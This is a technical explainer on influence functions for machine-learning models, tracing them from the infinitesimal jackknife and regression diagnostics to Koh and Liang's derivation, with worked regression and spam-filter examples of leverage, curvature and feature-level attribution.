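# Influence functions for neural networks: from training examples to the features that matter in them

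## Background: two ways to explain a prediction, and the statistics behind one of them

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much an average or a regression line depends on single data points. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used it to explain the predictions of neural networks. The method ranks training examples by their estimated effect on a given prediction, and an extension ranks the parts of each example.

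Suppose a spam filter is trained on 10,000 emails, each marked by a person as spam or legitimate, and then sends a genuine email from a bank to the spam folder. Which of the training emails led to this error, and what about them mattered (a phrase, a sender's address, a wrong label)?

### A fixed model, or a model that depends on its data

Most explanation methods instead identify which words in the bank's note led the filter to label it "spam". This is called feature attribution, or saliency, and it scores the parts of an input by their importance to the model's output. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), the paper that brought influence functions to neural networks, describes the usual methods as fitting a simpler model around the test input or perturbing the input and measuring how the prediction changes. Both keep the model fixed. If a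 batch of mislabelled emails caused the error, a saliency map may highlight the words "verify" and "account" in the bank's note, but it cannot show where the filter's response to those words came from.

Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the model's behaviour. It treats the model as something that can vary with the training data. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Influential Instances* describes this using the idea of a learner, the algorithm that takes in training data and produces a model. Different data would have produced a different model, which might have classified the note differently. The explanation is therefore a counterfactual about what the filter would have predicted if a given email had not been in the training set.

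*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that explain a model by showing training examples, and distinguishes similar examples from influential ones. A similar example is a near neighbour of the test input under some measure of distance, computed on the raw inputs or on the network's internal representations of them. Its similarity doesn't show how the model would differ without it. An influential example has a large effect on the state of the model, and it need not look like the test input.

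But the question about the spam filter was also about what in the emails mattered. Training-feature attribution combines both kinds of explanation. It scores the words in the training emails by their importance to the filter's verdict on the bank's note.

### What training does to the parameters

A training example $z = (x, y)$ consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$. For the filter, $x$ might list how often each word occurs in an email, and each count is a feature. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A simple filter has one weight per word, while a large language model has billions of weights. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident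 wrong one.

With $n$ training examples, the average training loss is

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

and training is a search for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make it as small as possible.

Two derivatives describe the shape of this loss around any setting of the parameters. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes and therefore how curved the loss is in each direction. The stronger the curvature in a direction, the less the parameters can move that way before the loss rises substantially.

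At the minimum, the gradient of $R$ is zero. Individual examples still have gradients, and each favours parameter values that would lower that example's loss, but together these gradients cancel. Removing one example upsets this balance, so the minimum moves. It moves far if the removed example had a large gradient in a direction of weak curvature, and hardly at all if the curvature in that direction is strong. The influence formula describes this shift algebraically. It assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is usually not true of neural networks.

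### Why not simply retrain?

The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining. One trains the model on all the data, trains it again without example $z$ to get new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$, and compares the two models on the test input:

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

The test loss is the most common quantity to compare, but any number that varies smoothly with the parameters works. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls the number that captures the behaviour of interest an observable.

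Molnar's chapter illustrates the procedure with an estimate of average income from ten people in the street. Suppose nine of them earn 30,000 a year and the tenth earns 130,000, so the average is 40,000. Leaving out the tenth person lowers the average by a quarter, to 30,000, while leaving out any one of the others raises it by about 1,100.

Recomputing an average ten times takes almost no time. For models, the total time grows quickly because every training example needs its own training run. The same chapter retrains a small penguin classifier 222 times, once for each bird in the data, and then calculates that a model that takes one day to train on 1,000 examples would need almost three years of retraining if the runs go one after another. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on small language models, and for one set of experiments they scored a sample of 5,000,000 training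 sentences, for which leave-one-out retraining would have meant training each model five million more times.

The need to trace predictions back to training examples has grown, and so has the computation required. People scrape large training sets from the web and label them with rough rules or non-expert workers, which produces outliers and wrong labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives these errors as a main reason for tracing predictions back to particular examples.

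### The jackknife and the influence curve

The method for avoiding retraining comes from earlier work in statistics. In June 1972 Louis Jaeckel, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, circulated an internal memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, about a standard procedure called the jackknife. The jackknife omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate, and uses the spread of the results to judge how variable the estimate is. Jaeckel (1972) observed that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. One could instead reduce its weight very slightly, divide the change in the estimate by the reduction in weight, and take the limit as the reduction approaches zero. That limit is a derivative, which one can often write down without recomputing the estimate.

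The ten incomes show how the derivative approximates the effect of removing a person. Each person has a weight of 1/10. The derivative of the average with respect to one person's weight is that person's income minus the average, which for the high earner is 130,000 − 40,000 = 90,000. Removing the high earner's weight of 1/10 should lower the average by about 9,000. The actual fall is 10,000. The estimate is a tenth too low because it follows a straight line, while the average is a slightly curved function of the weight. With 1,000 people, the estimate would be only 0.1% too low.

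Jaeckel also treated estimates that solve an equation, such as the parameter value that minimizes a loss. For a single parameter, the derivative is minus the example's gradient divided by the average curvature, an early form of the formula now used for networks. Jaeckel squared and averaged these derivatives to get a variance, and did not use them to work out which observation was responsible for what.

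Frank Hampel reached the same derivative while working on robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot spoil. Hampel's paper *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats an estimator $T$ as a function of a whole distribution $F$ and takes its first derivative. In the form found in lecture notes by Breheny, one mixes a small amount $\varepsilon$ of extra data at a single point $x$ into the distribution:

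$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is a distribution with all its mass at $x$. For the mean this comes to $x$ minus the mean, which has no upper limit, so one absurd value can drag the mean anywhere. The median behaves differently: if the richest person in the sample earned ten times more, it would not move.

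*Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) traces the construction further back, to work by Richard von Mises in 1947, and notes that Jaeckel's and Hampel's methods are identical despite their different motives. Statisticians used the influence function to judge the robustness of estimators and later to develop large-sample theory, according to *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024). For decades, neither method was meant to explain predictions. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and Liu (2018) likewise describe the infinitesimal jackknife as mostly a tool for proofs, then use it as a fast substitute for repeated refitting.

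### Regression diagnostics

The people who did want to know which data point was responsible were those fitting regressions. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring how far the fitted coefficients move when one deletes observation $i$, on a scale set by their statistical uncertainty. This seems to call for $n + 1$ separate regressions, but for linear regression an exact formula needs only the original fit:

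$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1 - v_i}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of coefficients, and $t_i$ is the residual (the gap between the observed value and the model's prediction) divided by its standard error. The leverage $v_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the observation's inputs are unusual.

A point can be influential because the model fits it badly, because it lies far from the other data, or both. Cook's paper gives four imaginary points with scaled residuals of 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All four have the same influence, but a search for large residuals would pick out the last and miss the first. The paper's real data, 16 yearly records of American employment from 1947 to 1962, show the same problem. The year with the largest scaled residual is 1956, but the most influential year is 1951, with an influence score of 0.61 against 0.23 for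 1956. Cook notes that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

Cook and Weisberg (1982) collected this work in the book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, which Koh and Liang cite for the basic influence formula. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, wrote that Hampel's influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics. He preferred to study small changes to a model directly, including changes to the input variables and to the weights of the data points.

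That 1986 paper also contains a warning that applies to everything built on the derivative. It compares two data points whose deletion would move a regression equally far. One has a leverage of 0.95 and a small residual, the other a leverage of 0.01 and a large residual. Yet the paper's measure of sensitivity to small changes of weight is about 0.02 for the high-leverage point and 6.9 for the other. In linear regression, the true shift from removing a point is the derivative's estimate divided by $1 - v_i$, where $v_i$ is the point's leverage, so the estimate for the high-leverage point is too small by a factor of twenty. One family of corrections accounts for the missing example's effect on the curvature, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) dates the study of this family to at least 1981.

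### What changed in 2017

Koh and Liang write that most of the early experiments used small data sets, and they cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 data points and 10 parameters. The examples in Cook's 1977 paper are even smaller, with 16 and 13 observations. Koh and Liang first tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, then went on to neural networks. Large models are difficult because the formula requires inverting the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Koh and Liang used methods from optimisation that get the needed result without writing the matrix down. They also compared the estimates with actual retraining, including for a network that had not reached a minimum.

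Koh and Liang's well-known paper drew on existing theory. Cook had shown in 1977 how to apply the deletion measure to a single prediction, and the 1986 paper had perturbed inputs. Koh and Liang combined these ideas and applied them to models that nobody could inspect by eye, to answer the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" They also derived how changing a training example's input affects the loss on a test example, and pointed out that this identifies the features of the training example most responsible for the prediction.

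### Helpful, harmful and the sign of a score

From here on, a training example is *helpful* for a given test example if removing it would raise the loss on that test example, and *harmful* if removing it would lower the loss. The emails that led the spam filter to misjudge the bank's note are harmful for that note. Neither term describes the quality of the training example. A correctly labelled scam that imitates a bank can be harmful for the genuine note and helpful for another scam.

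Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative of the test loss when an example gets more weight, so helpful examples have negative scores, though they often plot the negated value. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign from the formula, which makes the scores of helpful examples positive. The sign also flips when the observable measures success rather than loss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scores training data by their effect on a robot's performance and defines two influences with opposite signs, one for leaving an example out and one for adding an example.

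| Score | An example that improves the model's behaviour | An example that worsens it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in test loss after removal | positive | negative |
| Koh and Liang: derivative of test loss with added weight | negative | positive |
| Sindlinger and colleagues: same formula without the minus sign | positive | negative |
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*: change in performance, leave-one-out | negative | positive |
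| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*: change in performance, add-one-in | positive | negative |

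## How the influence of one training example is derived

Koh and Liang derive the basic influence formula in a short appendix, which they describe as "not fully rigorous" but which shows where each assumption is used. Omitting one of the terms it drops can make the formula badly underestimate the effect of removing an example.

### From a perturbed objective to a derivative

The derivation starts from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, which minimise the average training loss $R$. Upweighting an example $z$ adds $\varepsilon$ times its loss to the objective and gives new parameters:

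$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big\{R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big\}.$$

The example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so its total weight is now $1/n + \varepsilon$. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023) describes this as multiplying the example's loss by $1+\varepsilon$, but for an average the multiplier is $1 + n\varepsilon$.

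The perturbed parameters are themselves a minimum, so the gradient of the perturbed objective is zero there:

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon).$$

This first-order condition is exact. It doesn't yet give an answer, because the unknown $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ appears inside both gradients. Koh and Liang therefore expand the gradients around the known $\hat\theta$. With $\Delta$ for the shift $\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ and $H$ for the Hessian $\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the Taylor expansion is

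$$0 \approx \big[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big] + \big[H + \varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta.$$

The expansion uses second derivatives, so the loss must be twice differentiable, and a loss with a corner is not differentiable there. The expansion also drops every term that shrinks faster than $\Delta$. This is safe as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, because $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ then approaches $\hat\theta$.

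Solving for the shift means inverting the matrix in the second bracket:

$$\Delta \approx -\big[H + \varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]^{-1}\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

Koh and Liang assume that $R$ is strictly convex, by which they mean that $H$ is positive definite, which means the loss curves upwards in every direction. This guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. (Strict convexity in the textbook sense does not guarantee this, since $\theta^4$ is strictly convex but its second derivative at the minimum is zero.) If the loss were flat in some direction, many settings of the parameters would be equally good, and there would be no single answer to where the minimum moves.

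The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is an exact minimum, so the term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero and drops out. If training stopped early, this term equals some nonzero gradient $g$, and the solution contains an extra shift of $-H^{-1}g$ that does not shrink with $\varepsilon$.

What remains is $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ multiplied by an inverse that itself contains $\varepsilon$. That inverse equals $H^{-1}$ plus a correction proportional to $\varepsilon$, and multiplying the correction by $\varepsilon\nabla L$ gives something of order $\varepsilon^2$. Koh and Liang drop it. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

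$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The vector $-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction in which the example's own loss falls fastest. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ stretches this vector along directions where the average loss has weak curvature and shrinks it along directions where the curvature is strong. Koh and Liang describe the calculation as a single Newton step. The step approximates the loss surface near $\hat\theta$ with a quadratic bowl of the same curvature, tilts the bowl slightly towards parameters that lower the loss on $z$, and moves to the new lowest point.

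Sindlinger and colleagues reach the same result faster. They differentiate the first-order condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, which gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, and solve for the derivative. Giordano and colleagues justify the differentiation with the implicit function theorem. If the Hessian is invertible, the condition defines the parameters as a smooth function of the weights.

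The shorter route also shows that the derivative requires weaker assumptions than Koh and Liang make. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) requires only a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, whether or not it is the global minimum. Convexity still matters for interpreting the result. If the loss has only one minimum, retraining from scratch must reach the same minimum that the formula follows, but if the loss is non-convex, as it can be for a neural network, retraining may reach a different one.

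### From the parameters to a test loss

The influence on the parameters is a vector with as many entries as the model has weights, so it explains little by itself. The chain rule converts it into an effect on the loss at a test example:

$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

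Any other differentiable observable can take the place of the test loss, with its own gradient on the left of the product.

Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's weight completely. The remaining objective is the summed loss of the other $n-1$ examples divided by $n$, and it has the same minimum as their average. The estimated effect of removal is therefore

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

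which is positive for a helpful example. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the factor $1/n$, since it is the same for every training example and doesn't affect their ranking. Papers that sum the training loss instead of averaging it have no such factor, because their Hessian is $n$ times larger.

The Hessian $H$ is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the test example leaves the score unchanged. Because $H$ is positive definite, the estimate is never negative when both are the same example, which means that removing an example never lowers the estimated loss on that example. The same holds for real retraining. The retrained model minimises the loss on all the other examples, so if it also had a lower loss on the removed one, its total loss would be below the original minimum, which is impossible.

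The derivation covers only infinitesimal changes to an example's weight, but removing the example is a finite change. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe influence as the effect of removing an infinitesimal weight, extrapolated linearly to full removal. The accuracy of this extrapolation depends on the terms of order $\varepsilon^2$.

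### A regression with three points

A small example shows how far off the estimate can be. The model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and the loss is half the squared residual. Three training examples determine the two weights.

| Example | Input | Label | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 7/3 | −1/3 |

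No choice of weights fits all three examples exactly. Weights of (1, 2) fit A and B but predict 3 for C. The least-squares solution is $\hat\theta = (2/3,\ 5/3)$.

The loss gradient of each example is minus its residual times its input. That gives $(-1/3,\,0)$ for A, $(0,\,-1/3)$ for B and $(1/3,\,1/3)$ for C, and the three add up to zero, as they must at a minimum. The Hessian is the average of the products $xx^{\top}$:

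$$H = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For A, the formula gives $-H^{-1}(-1/3,\,0)^{\top} = (2/3,\,-1/3)^{\top}$. Removing A corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/3$, so the estimated change in the weights is $(-2/9,\ 1/9)$. The prediction at the input (1, 0) is the first weight, so removing A should lower it by 2/9, from 2/3 to 4/9.

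Weights of (0, 2) fit B and C exactly, so retraining without A gives a prediction of 0 at (1, 0). The prediction falls by 2/3 and the second weight rises by 1/3. Both changes are in the direction the influence function estimated, but three times as large.

To see why, give A a weight of $w$ in the summed loss, where 1 is its normal weight and 0 means removal. The prediction at (1, 0) then works out as

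$$\frac{2w}{1+2w}.$$

At $w = 1$ the slope of this curve is 2/9, and the influence function uses that slope down to $w = 0$. The real curve steepens to a slope of 2 over that range. Above $w = 1$ it flattens, so doubling A's weight raises the prediction by only 2/15, while the influence function estimates 2/9. Koh and colleagues make the same point about groups of examples, where influence tends to underestimate the effect of removing data and overestimate the effect of adding it.

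In the derivation, the missing piece is the term $\varepsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)$, A's own contribution to the curvature. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full data set even though A is leaving it. Keeping the term gives what the literature calls the Newton step approximation:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big[H - \frac{1}{n}\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\Big]^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

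For A this comes to $(-2/3,\ 1/3)$, exactly the true change. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, explain that the Newton step is always exact for least squares because the loss is quadratic. For other losses it is an approximation, but often a good one. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions*, the statistician Daryl Pregibon observed in 1981 that it was remarkably accurate for logistic regression. However, the Newton step takes more computation, because each removal needs a new inverse, while the influence function uses the same $H^{-1}$ for every training example.

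### Leverage

In least squares, the correction depends only on the example's leverage, which for an input $x$ is

$$v = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, so that $X^{\top}X = nH$. For A it is 2/3. Leverage measures how strongly an example's label determines the model's prediction for that same example: if A's label rose by 1, the prediction at (1, 0) would rise by 2/3. With a leverage of 1 the model reproduces the example's label whatever it is, and with a leverage of 0 the label has no effect on its own prediction.

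The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after subtracting a product $xx^{\top}$. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses it to show that removing an example from the Hessian turns $v$ into $v/(1-v)$. This is why the true shift is the influence estimate divided by $1-v$. For A, the true shift is $1/(1-2/3) = 3$ times the estimate.

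The same factor applies to predictions at other inputs. Geertsema and Geertsema quote Cook and Weisberg's formula for the effect on prediction $i$ of deleting example $j$,

$$\frac{K_{ij}\,r_j}{1-K_{jj}},$$

where $r_j$ is the residual, $K_{ij} = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_j$, and $K_{jj}$ is the leverage. The numerator is the size of the influence estimate and the denominator is the correction. (The numerator also equals the effect of moving the example's label onto the model's current prediction, in A's case from 1 to 2/3.)

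The correction accounts for the fact that training on A shrinks A's own residual. Without A, the model predicts 0 at (1, 0), and the gap to A's label is 1. Training on A multiplies this residual by $1-v$, reducing it to 1/3, and the influence formula then uses the smaller residual to measure how much A matters. A regression handout from Carnegie Mellon University explains the extreme case, where a point with leverage near 1 has a residual near zero because the fitted line passes almost through it. Such a point can have a small gradient even if the fit depends heavily on it.

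A further error appears when the observable is a loss. If the test example is A itself, removing A from the training set raises its loss from 1/18 to 1/2, an increase of 4/9. The influence estimate is 2/27, one sixth of the actual increase. Correcting for leverage raises the estimate to 2/9. The remaining 2/9 comes from the curvature of the squared loss, which grows faster than a straight line as the prediction moves away from the label.

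| Effect of removing A | Influence estimate | Corrected for leverage | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (1, 0) | −2/9 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Prediction at (0, 1) | +1/9 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Loss on A | +2/27 | +2/9 | +4/9 |

### Why the error shrinks when no point dominates

Fitting two parameters to three examples is close to the worst possible case. In least squares, the leverages of the training examples sum to the number of parameters, provided the data determine every weight. Here each of the three examples has a leverage of 2/3, for a total of 2. With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, the average leverage is $p/n$, which is small when examples far outnumber parameters.

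Suppose the training set held 100 copies of each of the three examples. The fitted weights and the average Hessian would not change, but the leverage of a single copy of A would be 1/150, and the influence estimate for removing it would be too small by less than 1%. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University give the general rule that if $r$ examples have identical inputs, none can have a leverage above $1/r$.

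Individual examples can have high leverage even when the average is low. If a word occurs in only one email out of 10,000, that email has a leverage of exactly 1 in an unregularised linear regression, because nothing else in the data determines the word's weight. Koh and colleagues find the same in classification, where the correction factor is large when few of the remaining examples lie in the direction of the removed one.

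A larger training set also makes each example less important, so the error has to shrink faster than the effect. Giordano and colleagues prove that it does, provided the Hessian stays invertible throughout the allowed range of parameters and does not change too abruptly near the solution. If the gradients are also bounded, the effect of removing a fixed number of examples falls in proportion to $1/n$, and the error of the estimate falls in proportion to $1/n^2$.

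Rubinstein and Hopkins object that requiring strong curvature everywhere is unrealistic even for many convex problems. They prove that the Newton step is accurate as long as the conditions hold near it, and then calculate the errors for logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs and $d$ features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step for one removed example is about $d/n^2$, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence function is about $d^{3/2}/n^2$. So with many features, nearly all of the influence function's error comes from ignoring the change in curvature. The parameters shift by about $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$, which is again the average leverage.

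*Rescaled Influence Functions* tests the correction on real data. For logistic regression, the leverage has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability, and multiplying each influence estimate by $1/(1-v)$ takes almost no extra computation once $H^{-1}$ is available. The experiments removed groups of examples from several data sets and refitted the model. On a collection of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, the plain and corrected estimates were similar as long as reviews far outnumbered features. On smaller samples of the same reviews, the plain estimates got worse while the corrected ones stayed accurate. Strong regularisation, which adds the same curvature in every direction regardless of which examples are present, also made the two estimates similar.

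The order of the scores often matters more than their size when the goal is to explain a prediction. If all the leverages are about equal, every estimate is too small by about the same proportion, so the order doesn't change. *Rescaled Influence Functions* uses this to explain a pattern that puzzled Koh and colleagues: across five data sets, the estimated effects of removing groups of training examples were usually too small, yet their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. However, it also reports that plain influence put the groups in the wrong order on a task of telling cats from dogs, while the corrected scores stayed accurate.

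### What the score contains: logistic regression

In least squares, the influence of an example depends on its residual and its input. Koh and Liang carry out the same analysis for logistic regression, a model that could serve as the spam filter. The label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for a legitimate email, and the model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\theta^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient is

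$$\nabla L(z,\theta) = -\,\sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x)\;y\,x.$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label, so it measures the model's error on the example. Putting the gradients of both examples into the influence formula gives

$$-\;y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}})}_{\text{test error}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x)}_{\text{training error}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x}_{\text{similarity}}.$$

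The product $y_{\text{test}}\,y$ is $+1$ if the two labels agree and $-1$ if they differ.

Examples that otherwise look alike can differ greatly in influence because of their training error. If the model gives an ordinary spam email a 99% probability of being spam, the email's training error is 0.01. If someone had mislabelled the same email as legitimate, and the model still gave that label only a 5% probability, the error would be 0.95 and the email would have 95 times as much influence. Koh and Liang conclude that outliers can dominate the model's parameters.

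The test error is the same factor for every training example, so it doesn't change their ranking for one test email, but it does affect comparisons between test emails. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to an email's correct label, the test error is 0.001 and no training example appears to matter much. Using the score $\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}}$ instead of the loss as the observable removes this factor.

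### Resistance

The remaining factor, $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x$, compares the two inputs. In logistic regression the curvature of the loss along a direction $u$ in parameter space is

$$u^{\top}Hu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(u^{\top}x_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that email $i$ is spam. An email contributes more if its input extends far in that direction, and more if the model is unsure about it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99%.

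Koh and Liang describe what $H^{-1}$ captures as "resistance", meaning how firmly the remaining examples hold the parameters in place when one example is taken out. If the word "invoice" occurs in a thousand emails, many of them hard to classify, changing its weight would raise the loss on many of those emails, so removing one of them barely changes the weight. If another word occurs in only three emails, removing one of them can change its weight a lot. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) describes the same dependence in a leave-one-out approximation that uses the Hessian of the remaining data, where gradients along flatter directions change the parameters most.

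### Why nearest neighbours miss some harmful examples

A common alternative is to look for the training examples closest to the test input in Euclidean distance. Because

$$\lVert x - x_{\text{test}}\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert x_{\text{test}}\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot x_{\text{test}},$$

the nearest neighbours are the inputs with the largest dot product $x\cdot x_{\text{test}}$ whenever all inputs have the same length. This ignores the labels and the training error, and it treats all directions alike.

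Koh and Liang compared the two approaches on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, using a 7 as the test image. Without $H^{-1}$, the score uses the dot product of the test and training images, which is never negative because pixel values are never negative. The sign of the score then depends only on the labels, so every training 7 counts as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With $H^{-1}$, many of the harmful training images were 7s. Koh and Liang show one of them, which makes the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

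This can happen even if the spam filter uses only the words "verify" and "account". Suppose its inverse Hessian is the matrix from the regression example. A training email marked as spam contains "verify" once and "account" three times, so $x = (1, 3)$. The test email, also spam, contains "verify" once, so $x_{\text{test}} = (1, 0)$. The labels agree and the dot product of the two inputs is 1, but $H^{-1}x = (-1,\ 5)$ has a dot product of −1 with the test input, so the training email is harmful.

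This happens because the two words tend to occur together in the training data. Raising both weights would change the scores of many emails, while raising one and lowering the other would change them much less. Counting the training email more heavily therefore raises the weight of "account" a lot and lowers the weight of "verify" slightly. As a result, a spam email that contains only "verify" gets a lower spam score.

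The influence score uses an ordinary dot product, but in different coordinates. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a positive definite $H$ has a symmetric square root, so one can multiply each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ and then take the dot product. This stretches the space along directions of weak curvature and compresses it along directions of strong curvature. Two images with an acute angle between them in pixel space can be more than 90 degrees apart after this change.

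Koh and Liang also removed the training error from the formula, and found that many training images with almost no influence then appeared to have a lot. With both the training error and $H^{-1}$ missing, the scores agreed poorly with the full ones. These comparisons use the full influence score as the standard, so they show only that the omitted factors change the result. Koh and Liang tested the full formula by retraining a logistic regression on all ten digits. They chose a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, retrained with each of the 500 removed in turn, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

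Much of this decomposition carries over to neural networks. For a network with a single output $f_\theta(x)$, Geertsema and Geertsema use the chain rule to write the gradient of an example's loss as the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. With the logistic loss, the size of the first factor is again the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. The influence of a training example is therefore still a product of two errors and a similarity, but the similarity now compares the output gradients $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$ and $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ instead of the inputs. Two images that look nothing alike count as similar if the same weight changes would raise the output for both, allowing for the curvature. Because a network's Hessian is often not positive definite, the calculation usually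 needs damping.

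## Changing an example's features or its label instead of its weight

Removing an email from the training set removes all its words and its label together, so the email's influence score can't show which word caused the spam filter's error, or whether the label did. Koh and Liang address this with a second counterfactual, in which they keep the email in the training set but change its words or label.

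### Moving weight to an edited copy

Take a training example $z = (x, y)$ and an edited copy $z_\delta = (x+\delta,\, y)$. The aim is to estimate what retraining would give with the copy in place of the original. Koh and Liang turn this into a question about weights, which the influence function can already answer. They add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the copy's loss to the training objective and subtract the same amount of the original's:

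$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\,\big\{R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_\delta,\theta) - \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big\}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the trained model. At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the original example's loss cancels and the edited copy has the full weight of one example, so the objective is the one for the edited training set.

The new objective upweights one example and downweights another. To first order the two effects add up, so the derivative is the influence of the copy minus the influence of the original:

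$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Multiplying by $1/n$ gives the estimated shift in the parameters when the copy replaces the original:

$$\hat\theta_{z\to z_\delta} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

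(Koh and Liang's paper has a sign slip at this step. It multiplies the difference of the two influences by $-1/n$ instead of $+1/n$, but the formulas after it have the right sign.)

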